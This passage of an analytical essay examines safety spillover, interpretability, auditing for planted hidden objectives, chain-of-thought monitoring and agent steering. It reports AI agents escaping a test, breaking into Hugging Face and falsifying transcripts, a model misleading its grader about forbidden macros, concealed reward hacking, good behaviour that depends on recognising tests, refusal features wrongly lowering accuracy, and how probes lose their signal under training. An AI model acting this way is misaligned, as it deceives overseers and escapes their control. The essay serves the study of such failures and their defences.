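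They also found exceptions. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests measured something clearly different from tests of whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, and models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second. A developer who reports only the first can therefore make a model look safer by making it less useful.

For AI agents, the relationship between capability and safety depends on which danger is measured. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the general knowledge of up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. More knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge was almost unrelated to resistance to jailbreaks. When the researchers extended the blackmail comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened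 to −0.16, so the apparent decline in safety may not be a general trend.

A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. One of the tests, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on it, and the one with the best score was among the least knowledgeable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one might judge GPT-5 less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon however badly it behaved.

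Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge had considerably different safety scores depending on the developer. The comparison included too few models per developer to show what the safer developers did differently, but it suggests that developers can improve safety without waiting for more capable models.

Weak measures of safety could also affect the order of future research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that when AI systems do more of the research, they may speed up capabilities more than safety, because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher can try thousands of ideas for raising a score, but this does little for safety if no score measures it well.

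### Whether safety researchers should avoid spillover

Some people conclude that safety researchers and their funders should stick to work with little spillover. Ren and colleagues want the field to define itself by goals that are measurably separate from general capability. Capability research already has far more money and staff, so it hardly needs help from the few people working on safety. Research that sounds protective may also have dual uses. In an *Expert Survey* (2025) on research priorities, one respondent worried that work on predicting new AI capabilities would also advance them, which could offset the benefits.

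A milder version is based on intent. The forum post *Request stop advancing AI capabilities* asks people to stop working directly to make the most advanced systems more capable, but exempts alignment researchers who sometimes advance capabilities as a side effect. A funder could also treat research and publication as separate decisions. If a safety method has a large spillover, its inventors could share it privately with a few developers, though other developers would then lack its protection.

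Christiano thinks avoiding useful safety work would be a mistake. He compares it to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn voters against taxation. He also thinks holding back RLHF would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so he thinks early delays are worth less than Gan's calculations imply.

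Reliability can itself be a safety property. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. But if an AI system's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and people then use it for twenty times as many decisions, the number of errors doubles. A more reliable assistant is also more useful to an attacker. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes blocking misuse while leaving the same capability available for other uses. It points out that safety would be easy if it were the only goal, since nobody would have to build advanced AI.

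Another argument for safety work that improves products is that it brings in revenue, which can pay for more safety research. But revenue also pays for capability research. If the company uses the revenue to buy more compute and divides the compute as in Gan's full-speed scenario, capability research gets ten times as much as safety research. The argument works only if the company spends the new money differently or learns far more from each unit of safety compute.

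Both sides rely on the idea that other people will advance capabilities anyway. Those who want to avoid spillover conclude that safety researchers can wait for stronger models without building them, while Christiano concludes that spillover does little harm. If the idea is true, safety researchers lose little by avoiding spillover, but they also achieve little by it. Avoiding spillover matters most for ideas that nobody else is close to having, so safety researchers should be more careful with those. For other ideas, a rule against all spillover seems too strict, because it would reject the error-detection project in the first table even though that project shrinks the gap more than the one without spillover.

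### The 45-degree law

Yang, Lu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in China reject the choice between safety and capability. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), they propose that the two should improve at the same rate, which gives a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Despite the name "law", this is a recommendation, and it allows small departures from the line. If capability gets too far ahead, a system first crosses a "yellow line", which calls for stricter testing. Past a further "red line", the dangers are catastrophic and include systems that copy or improve themselves without human control.

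*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that leading models score higher on capability than on safety, which puts them below the line. It recommends checking after each upgrade that a system is still within a defined safety margin, and halting progress if it is not. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on systems that act in places such as laboratories and power plants, adopts the idea as a long-term principle.

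The laboratory's main practical example is a model called SafeWork-R1. Its developers first trained its general abilities and then trained safety and capability together, using automatic checkers to score its answers. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) presents the result as proof that the two can advance together. The result is good evidence that safety training need not make a model less capable, but one model cannot show that safety will keep pace with capability across many generations of AI, which is what the law is about.

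The law is also weaker than differential technological development, which aims to put protection first. If safety stands at 40 and capability at 60 on some agreed scale, and both rise by five points a year, they are advancing at 45 degrees, but safety never catches up. To close the gap, safety would have to improve faster than capability for a while. Sun and colleagues also worry that too much emphasis on safety might hold back innovation unnecessarily. For a technology that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, some delay seems reasonable if it keeps safety somewhat ahead.

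There is also no agreed scale for measuring safety and capability progress. A test designer can change the angle of the line by adding easy questions to a safety benchmark or hard ones to a capability benchmark. The invented projects at the start of this section avoid this problem by measuring both kinds of progress in months, but nobody knows how to measure real projects that way.

### Who can judge spillover in advance

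Even in hindsight, Christiano and Habryka disagreed by a factor of at least two about the effect of ChatGPT. A researcher choosing a project has much less evidence. A commenter on the forum post *A note about differential technological development* observes that most of the ways a project might help alignment have not happened yet, so people can reach almost any conclusion about its net effect and will be tempted to choose the one that lets them continue.

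The forum post *Project Proposal* raises the same concern about motivated reasoning and adds groupthink, since researchers may not worry about spillover if their colleagues don't. Its author had dropped several ambitious capability projects because of their possible effects, but somebody else did each of them soon afterwards. That experience supports the view that individual restraint often achieves little. But as far as the author knew, nobody had evaluated the trade-off systematically.

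Before publishing a new method, researchers can measure part of its spillover by applying it to an existing model and reporting how much both safety and general capability change. This test would catch a method that raises safety scores merely by making the model more accurate. It would probably have missed much of RLHF's spillover, which came largely from new users, new investment and rivalry between companies. Judging such effects requires knowing the market as well as the method, so the researchers who invented the method may not be the best judges. Independent reviewers would have less reason to favour a particular answer, though they would face the same uncertainty.

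It may be easier to judge what a project is trying to establish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes ordinary AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, from safety research, which has to show what a system cannot be made to do. If a model passes 99.9% of tests, a safety researcher should be most interested in the 0.1% it fails. By this standard, a project that looks for such failures would clearly count as safety research. The standard is little help in judging spillover, however, because developers can use knowledge of the same failures to build a better product.

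### Classifying research for audits

These difficulties matter in practice when an outsider has to check how a company uses its compute. According to Gan, compute is fairly easy to detect and count, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell whether the purpose is safety. The record of an RLHF training run could look much the same whether the company wanted fewer harmful answers or more subscribers.

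*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a system of audited disclosures. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and what model and data it used. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into categories, and an independent auditor would verify the published totals. In an illustrative disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capability research and 4% to research with minimal effects on capability. Conversations with customers would be treated separately if the company later used them for training, since they would then contribute to capabilities.

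Larsen and Dean count research as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they cannot give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot get large capability gains from compute labelled as something else.

This strict definition makes cheating harder, but it doesn't account for the ratio of safety gains to capability gains. Suppose a rule limits capability work to 20% of a company's compute. The error-detection project, which gains three months of safety for every month of capability, would have to compete for that 20% with projects that only add capability. A company trying to stay ahead of its rivals might well drop it. A looser definition would protect such projects, but it would also let a company label RLHF as safety research and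 exceed the limit. An auditor could reduce the problem by creating a separate category for mixed research, with its own limit and closer inspection.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests naming the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Companies would have an incentive to move resources out of these activities only after crossing a threshold. Auditors would work from a list instead of a general definition of capability research, though someone would have to update the list as methods changed.

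Misclassifying research could also make a rule cost more or less than a regulator expects. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares of compute before knowing how productive safety research will be, but only if safety research does not also advance capabilities. If it does, the same shares lead to different dates for new capabilities and a different cost to customers. A regulator would therefore want auditors to estimate how much each kind of safety research advances capabilities, as well as how much compute it uses.

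## Whether interpretability should come before more capable models

AI developers can build models that nobody can explain, so interpretability is already behind capabilities. People who want to correct this order make claims of very different strength:

1. Nobody should build a model that nobody can explain.
2. Interpretability should reach a stated standard before models reach a stated level of danger.
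3. Interpretability should get more money, compute and people than it does now.

A ban on unexplained models would have stopped the development of language models years ago, and hardly anyone defends it as a rule for all AI. People have safely used many things before they could explain them. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists found out how it relieves pain, because experience and trials had shown its effects. But trials are informative because aspirin works the same way whether or not anyone is watching. If a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test, good test results are much weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and there is more reason to study its internal workings. This is a reason to explain the behaviour that could cause a catastrophe, but not everything a model does.

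The best-known argument for a deadline is in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He thought nobody could stop AI's progress but people could change the order in which they build things, which is close to Bostrom's reply to determinism. He thought a single data centre might do the work of a "country of geniuses" by 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

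Amodei's longer-term aim was a "brain scan" for AI models that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie. He would bet strongly on a reliable version within five to ten years (by 2030 to 2035). By his dates, powerful AI could arrive up to nine years before the scan. To narrow the gap, he proposed more research, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. Export controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could spend part of it on interpretability. Even a two-year lead would not be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2027 and the scan in 2030, though he added that partial progress also helps.

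He did not want the law to require such scans yet, because interpretability was too immature for anyone to know what to require, so his deadline is a target with no penalty for missing it. He also supports the more modest claim about resources, and has urged Google DeepMind, OpenAI and academic researchers to work more on interpretability.

### How looking inside a model could reduce risk

Developers could use interpretability during training to check whether a model has learned what they meant to teach it. For example, they use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons, the small calculating units inside a model, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge about cyberattacks instead of removing it. An ordinary quiz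 might not reveal the difference, because the model answers badly in both cases.

An auditor could use interpretability to search a model for hidden aims before release. Asking the model about its aims is unreliable if they involve deception, and Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. Once the model is in use, a monitor could stop an agent whose internal activity indicates that it is cheating or breaking into a computer.

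All of these uses require a way to read **activations**. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in each of its many layers. The model uses information in the activations to choose its next word, but nobody can read that information just by looking at the numbers.

### Probes

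A probe is a simple formula that looks for one concept in the activations. To build one that detects cheating, a developer collects transcripts, labels the ones in which the model cheated, and records the activations at one layer. A program then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate the two groups. For a new list of activations $h$, the probe estimates the probability of cheating as

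$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w \cdot h$ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only three, with weights (0.8, 0, 0.35) and $b = -1$. Activations of (2, 0, 1) give $w \cdot h = 1.95$ and a probability of 72%.

Probes take so little compute that they can be run on everything a model writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect this signal in real time.

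But a probe detects only what its developer thought to look for, and when the danger is rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a probe catches 99% of cheating and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest actions. If one action in 10,000 is cheating, then in a million actions the probe catches 99 of the 100 cheats and wrongly flags about 1,000 honest actions, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

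A probe can also stop working if developers use it in training. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a case in which training penalises the model whenever the probe detects cheating but still rewards successful cheating. Such training may stop the cheating, or it may move the signal somewhere the probe does not measure. The probe in the example above gives no weight to the second number, so if the signal for cheating changes from (2, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 0), the estimated probability falls to 27%, although the model cheats as much as before. A developer who trains against a probe therefore needs a different way to check whether the cheating has stopped.

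### Features and circuits

Researchers can try to list all the concepts a model uses instead of looking for one at a time. Amodei recounts that this was hard because, although some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as cars, most neurons in early language models seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is **superposition**, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. With two neurons, a model could represent three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three different directions. Neither neuron has a single meaning, but the pattern across both shows which concept is present.

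A **sparse autoencoder** is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It approximates the activations as a sum of directions $d_i$, called features, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$ that is zero or positive. Training looks for the features and strengths that minimise

$$\Big\|h - \sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, usually with help from an AI model. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of those in Sonnet.

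Features that affect one another form a **circuit**. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers can test an explanation like this by changing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as they predicted.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two possible answers. The model answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the errors to features for detecting harm and refusing requests, which together prevented parts of the model from attending to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, so that feature accounted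 for most of the errors, though the experiment covered one narrow behaviour in an old model.

### Translating activations into text

A newer method produces descriptions in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations for a single token and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only that description and tries to recover the original activations. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction more accurate. If $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average of the activations in a large sample, its accuracy is

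$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first taught it to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

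A description should contain real information about the activations if the reconstructor can recover them from it. But a description can score well without being true or even readable, for instance if the two copies have developed a private code. The researchers found little sign of such a code, since reordering the points or translating the text into French hardly lowered the score. They also tested whether the descriptions matched what drives the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse, turned it back into activations and used the difference to adjust the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

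The descriptions often include invented details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text, and further training did not make such details rarer. General themes are more reliable than specific claims, especially themes that recur over several tokens. The researchers could check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no equivalent way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

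The method also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens to describe the activations for one token, so describing a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. The Jacobian lens, a technique that needs less compute, uses one fixed calculation per layer to read out which concepts are present. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

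### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers rarely know a model's true objective, so they test their tools on models they have given a hidden one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the reward model used in RLHF by exploiting its supposed flaws. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

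Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, questions to the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model. This shows the value of access to a model's internals and training data, but not of interpretability in particular, since searching the training data also helped a great deal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same objective to test text translation. An AI agent could question a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective and use various tools. It succeeded only if it identified the underlying motive, not just odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with text translation succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability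 tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not for the motive that connected them.

Despite an impressive fivefold improvement, at least 85% of the investigations still failed. The result also depended on which layer the researchers chose. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular habits but not the reward model. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well without text translation, and adding it did not help. The method is therefore most useful when nobody knows which data caused the problem, which is probably the usual case when nobody planted the aim. An unplanted aim might also be harder to find, because no document in the training data describes it.

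### Assessments before release

Anthropic has also used interpretability on models it was about to release. In a talk published as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, singles out Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his approach. That model often wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising that it was being tested.

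Researchers used text translation to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested when it wrote nothing about it. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any token referred to a test. They counted 16% of transcripts from an evaluation of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, though the model never mentioned a test in them. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations with users. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's own text never mentioned a test.

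The measure is rough. In one test involving blackmail, it found fewer cases of the model recognising a test than the model's own text showed, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use it to compare situations, not to estimate how often recognition occurs. The comparisons still give a reason not to trust good behaviour in tests that look artificial.

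In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used macros, a kind of programming shortcut, after being told not to, and added a line to its code saying it had used none. The descriptions described that line as a way to mislead the grader, which the model's written reasoning did not mention. The method also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, so researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such examples.

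### The retreat from full explanation

As these practical uses grew, leading teams scaled back their hopes of explaining a whole model. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an earlier report in which the team described negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave that research lower priority.

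Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding a model's mechanisms, and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining the mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

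In 2025, a funder who wanted to give interpretability more resources might have read Amodei's essay and paid for a better catalogue of features. By late 2026, the teams with the most experience thought other interpretability work would reduce risk sooner.

Not everyone accepts that full explanation is so hard. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions he classified have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, offers his view as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function.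 Knowing what each neuron does would also not explain how billions of connections between neurons produce a plan. Tests by Shone and Dunlap provide some independent support. Single neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour, though they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did. If Cammarata is right, the retreat from full explanation was premature, so it seems sensible to keep funding some work on it.

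### Readable reasoning

The same question of order arises in the design of models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can monitor this text without any of the methods above. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Tomek Korbak et al., 2025) calls such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for safety. On a hard task, a model of the usual design needs the text as working memory, so its plans are likely to appear there. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) support this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

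Developers could give up this advantage by building models that carry their reasoning forward as lists of numbers instead of words. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of several thousand numbers can convey far more. Such a model might reason more efficiently, but people could not read its reasoning directly. Korbak and his co-authors asked developers to consider this loss when choosing designs and training methods. A developer could avoid unreadable designs until tools for reading activations can replace reading the text.

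A serious incident in July 2026 shows how useful readable text can be. AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research later relied on about 1,300 transcripts. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. He attributes this partly to immature tools. Nanda and colleagues had written that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long periods in complex environments, as the agents in this incident did.

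But written reasoning has serious weaknesses. In the same incident, the agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in models of the usual design. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers who avoid unreadable designs may still end up with models that are hard to monitor.

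How much progress a company loses by waiting depends on how much more efficient the unreadable design is. If compute quadruples every year, as in Gan's model, a design that is 1.1 times as efficient is worth about 25 days of progress. A design that is ten times as efficient is worth about 20 months, and few companies would give that up while a rival used it. Avoiding unreadable designs seems clearly worthwhile when their advantage is small, since using them would mean losing a working safeguard before its replacement is ready. If the advantage is large, companies would probably need an agreement to avoid these designs, and someone would have to check that they kept it.

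### Whether researchers need stronger models first

AI companies can object that researchers need capable models to study capable models. Translating activations into text is an example, because the verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. The version for Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests of informativeness, even though it reconstructed activations less accurately than the versions for two weaker models. The researchers caution that differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret.

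Other progress did not require more capable models. Cammarata returned to an image model in which he had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Researchers can also still learn a lot from weak models. The audits that failed at least 85% of the time involved a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, which is far behind today's best models.

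The objection is right that interpretability cannot be complete before a new model exists, just as a vaccine developer may need the virus. Developers can still study each model before they release it or train a stronger one. Building the tools need not take long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the main stage of training their tool for an open model with 27 billion parameters in a day and a half on 16 chips. Interpreting the results is slower because researchers have to confirm each suspicion by other means.

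### Spillover from interpretability

Understanding how a model works may help people build a better one. Interpretability researchers discovered "induction heads", parts of a model that continue a pattern by finding where it occurred before and copying what came next. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tested for this ability while designing H3, an architecture for processing long texts with less computation. H3 did not replace the standard design, but it influenced later ones.

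The more common kind of spillover is probably commercial. Finding out why a model answers in Russian makes it a better product but doesn't prevent a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) observes that many of Anthropic's safety measures also made its models more reliable and controllable, which businesses value. Amodei said that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially where customers need explanations. For example, the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that market. He told competitors who disliked this to invest more in interpretability themselves. If they do, the competition speeds up safety research.

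Nobody has measured how many months of safety or capability progress interpretability research produces, so there is no reliable ratio between the two. There is some reason to expect the ratio to favour safety. Companies can already make models more capable by adding compute and data, without understanding them, whereas auditors have few ways other than interpretability to find a model's hidden aims. A complete explanation of how models work might change this if engineers could use it directly to design better ones. The recent shift towards monitoring and auditing may therefore have reduced the spillover into capabilities, though that was not its purpose.

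### False confidence

Incomplete interpretability tools could make people feel safer than they are. Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous hidden aim, and an audit detects it in 15% of those models and never reports one that isn't there. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is still 8.6%. With a 95% detection rate, it would fall to about 0.6%. At today's success rates, a clean result is very weak evidence of safety, and a company that advertised one would be misleading the public.

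Repeating the audit helps only if the failures are independent. Ten independent audits would reduce the chance that all of them fail to 2.1%, but ten runs of the same tool will tend to miss the same things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model cannot verbalize some of the information in its activations, in which case no number of descriptions would reveal it.

A positive result is more useful than a negative one. If auditors find a hidden aim and confirm it by another method, the developer has a specific reason not to release the model. The danger of false confidence therefore counts strongly against using interpretability to certify that a model is safe, but only weakly against using it to detect problems. The case against detection would be stronger if companies cut back other safeguards because they had interpretability tools. That would be hard to justify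 while Anthropic's own team considers the tools too unreliable to be a primary defence.

### If nobody meets the standard

Anthropic still has until the end of 2027 to meet its target, but finding one planted motive in 15% of attempts is far from reliably detecting most problems. If a rule required a full account of every mechanism, researchers might never meet it, and the rule would then amount to a permanent ban on stronger models. The ban would also deprive people of medical and scientific uses of AI that carry little of the risk.

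A regulator could set a standard that researchers know how to test. For instance, auditors might have to find at least 18 of 20 objectives planted in models as capable as the one awaiting release, and report a nonexistent objective in no more than one of 20 ordinary models. Considerable uncertainty would remain, because the true detection rate after 18 successes out of 20 could plausibly be as low as 68%, and natural objectives may be harder to find than planted ones.

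The regulator would also have to decide what happens if a model reaches the danger level before audits are good enough. It could stop all work, or it could take the milder step of limiting how long the model acts without supervision or which systems it can reach until the audits improve. It could also exempt a company that shows its model is safe in some other way, since delaying a model that other safeguards already contain would gain nothing. Safety would be hardest to show for models that recognise tests and act for long periods on their own, because good behaviour in tests is weakest as evidence for them.

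## Whether steering methods should come before autonomous agents

Developers can steer a model without understanding how it works, so people who doubt that interpretability will be ready in time can still ask for reliable steering methods to come before autonomous agents. Companies already run agents that work unattended for many hours, so this order, too, can no longer be fully followed. But companies can still decide how much more freedom to give agents before they can rely on those agents to stay within their instructions.

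### Degrees of autonomy

An agent's autonomy depends on its permissions, the length of its tasks and how often somebody checks its work. These can vary separately. A research assistant might read for eight hours without being able to change any files, while a trading program might spend a bank's money in a fraction of a second.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face rank systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the surrounding program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between prepared paths, picks tools, and decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, so it can do things that nobody listed in advance. Coding agents write and run code, so they are already close to the top of this scale.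 Developers restrict them with a sandbox, an isolated computer that is supposed to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything else.

Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure is already out of date. The best agents now often finish software work that would take a person a day or more, although "often" is a lower standard than "reliably".

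The frequency of human checks is easy to measure by counting the actions in an agent's log between human decisions. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without any human input. Software now does some of the checking in ordinary products. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous.

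### How developers steer a model

The main steering method is training on feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using scores for its answers, but developers can also score what an agent achieves, for instance by running its code to see whether it works. This makes the agent better at finishing tasks. Whether the agent also learns to respect limits depends on which violations the program or model that scores it can detect.

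Suppose an agent earns one point for solving a task, earns nothing for failing, and loses $c$ points for each detected violation. If the grader detects a fraction $d$ of violations, an agent that commits one violation to solve a task earns $1 - dc$ on average. An honest agent earns nothing on a task that can't be solved within the rules, so with 20% detection, honesty scores higher on average only if the penalty exceeds 5 points. If the grader also gives half a point for stopping and explaining the problem, the penalty only has to exceed 2.5 points. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes work on graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

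Developers can also train a model on written principles. In the method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle, and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers, then ask a model which of two answers fits the principles better and use these comparisons in place of human ones. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution. The version published in January 2026 mostly explains why Anthropic wants the behaviour it describes, and for now ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's other values.

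OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept firm boundaries but retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement where instructions run out. That seems right for an agent that will meet situations nobody foresaw, but judgement is harder to test than obedience to a rule. Anyone can search a log for payments that no person approved, whereas deciding whether an agent respected what its user values takes a judge, who may be wrong.

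A further method changes the model's activations while it runs. Researchers collect examples in which the model behaves as intended and others in which it does not, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction $v$. They then add a multiple of it to new activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the averages are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), then $v$ is (1, −1, 0), and with $\alpha = 0.5$, activations of (0, 2, 1) become (0.5, 1.5, 1). Steering needs no retraining, and a developer can vary its strength at any time. But a large $\alpha$ can make the model write nonsense, and anything else the model represents along the same direction changes too. So far the method seems more useful for experiments, such as suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it is being tested, than as a safeguard.

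The easiest way to steer a model is to tell it what to do. A developer can do this with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request. The system prompt usually works with a harness, the software that passes the model's actions to its tools and can block some of those actions.

### Measuring how well steering works

The basic measure is the violation rate, the share of runs in which an agent does something outside its instructions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) estimates it using 100 scenarios written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In each, an agent starts with a summary of failed attempts and has to solve a cybersecurity exercise against a named target. Another AI model simulates the agent's tools, so nothing reaches the real internet. The researchers count how often the agent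 attacks somebody outside the exercise.

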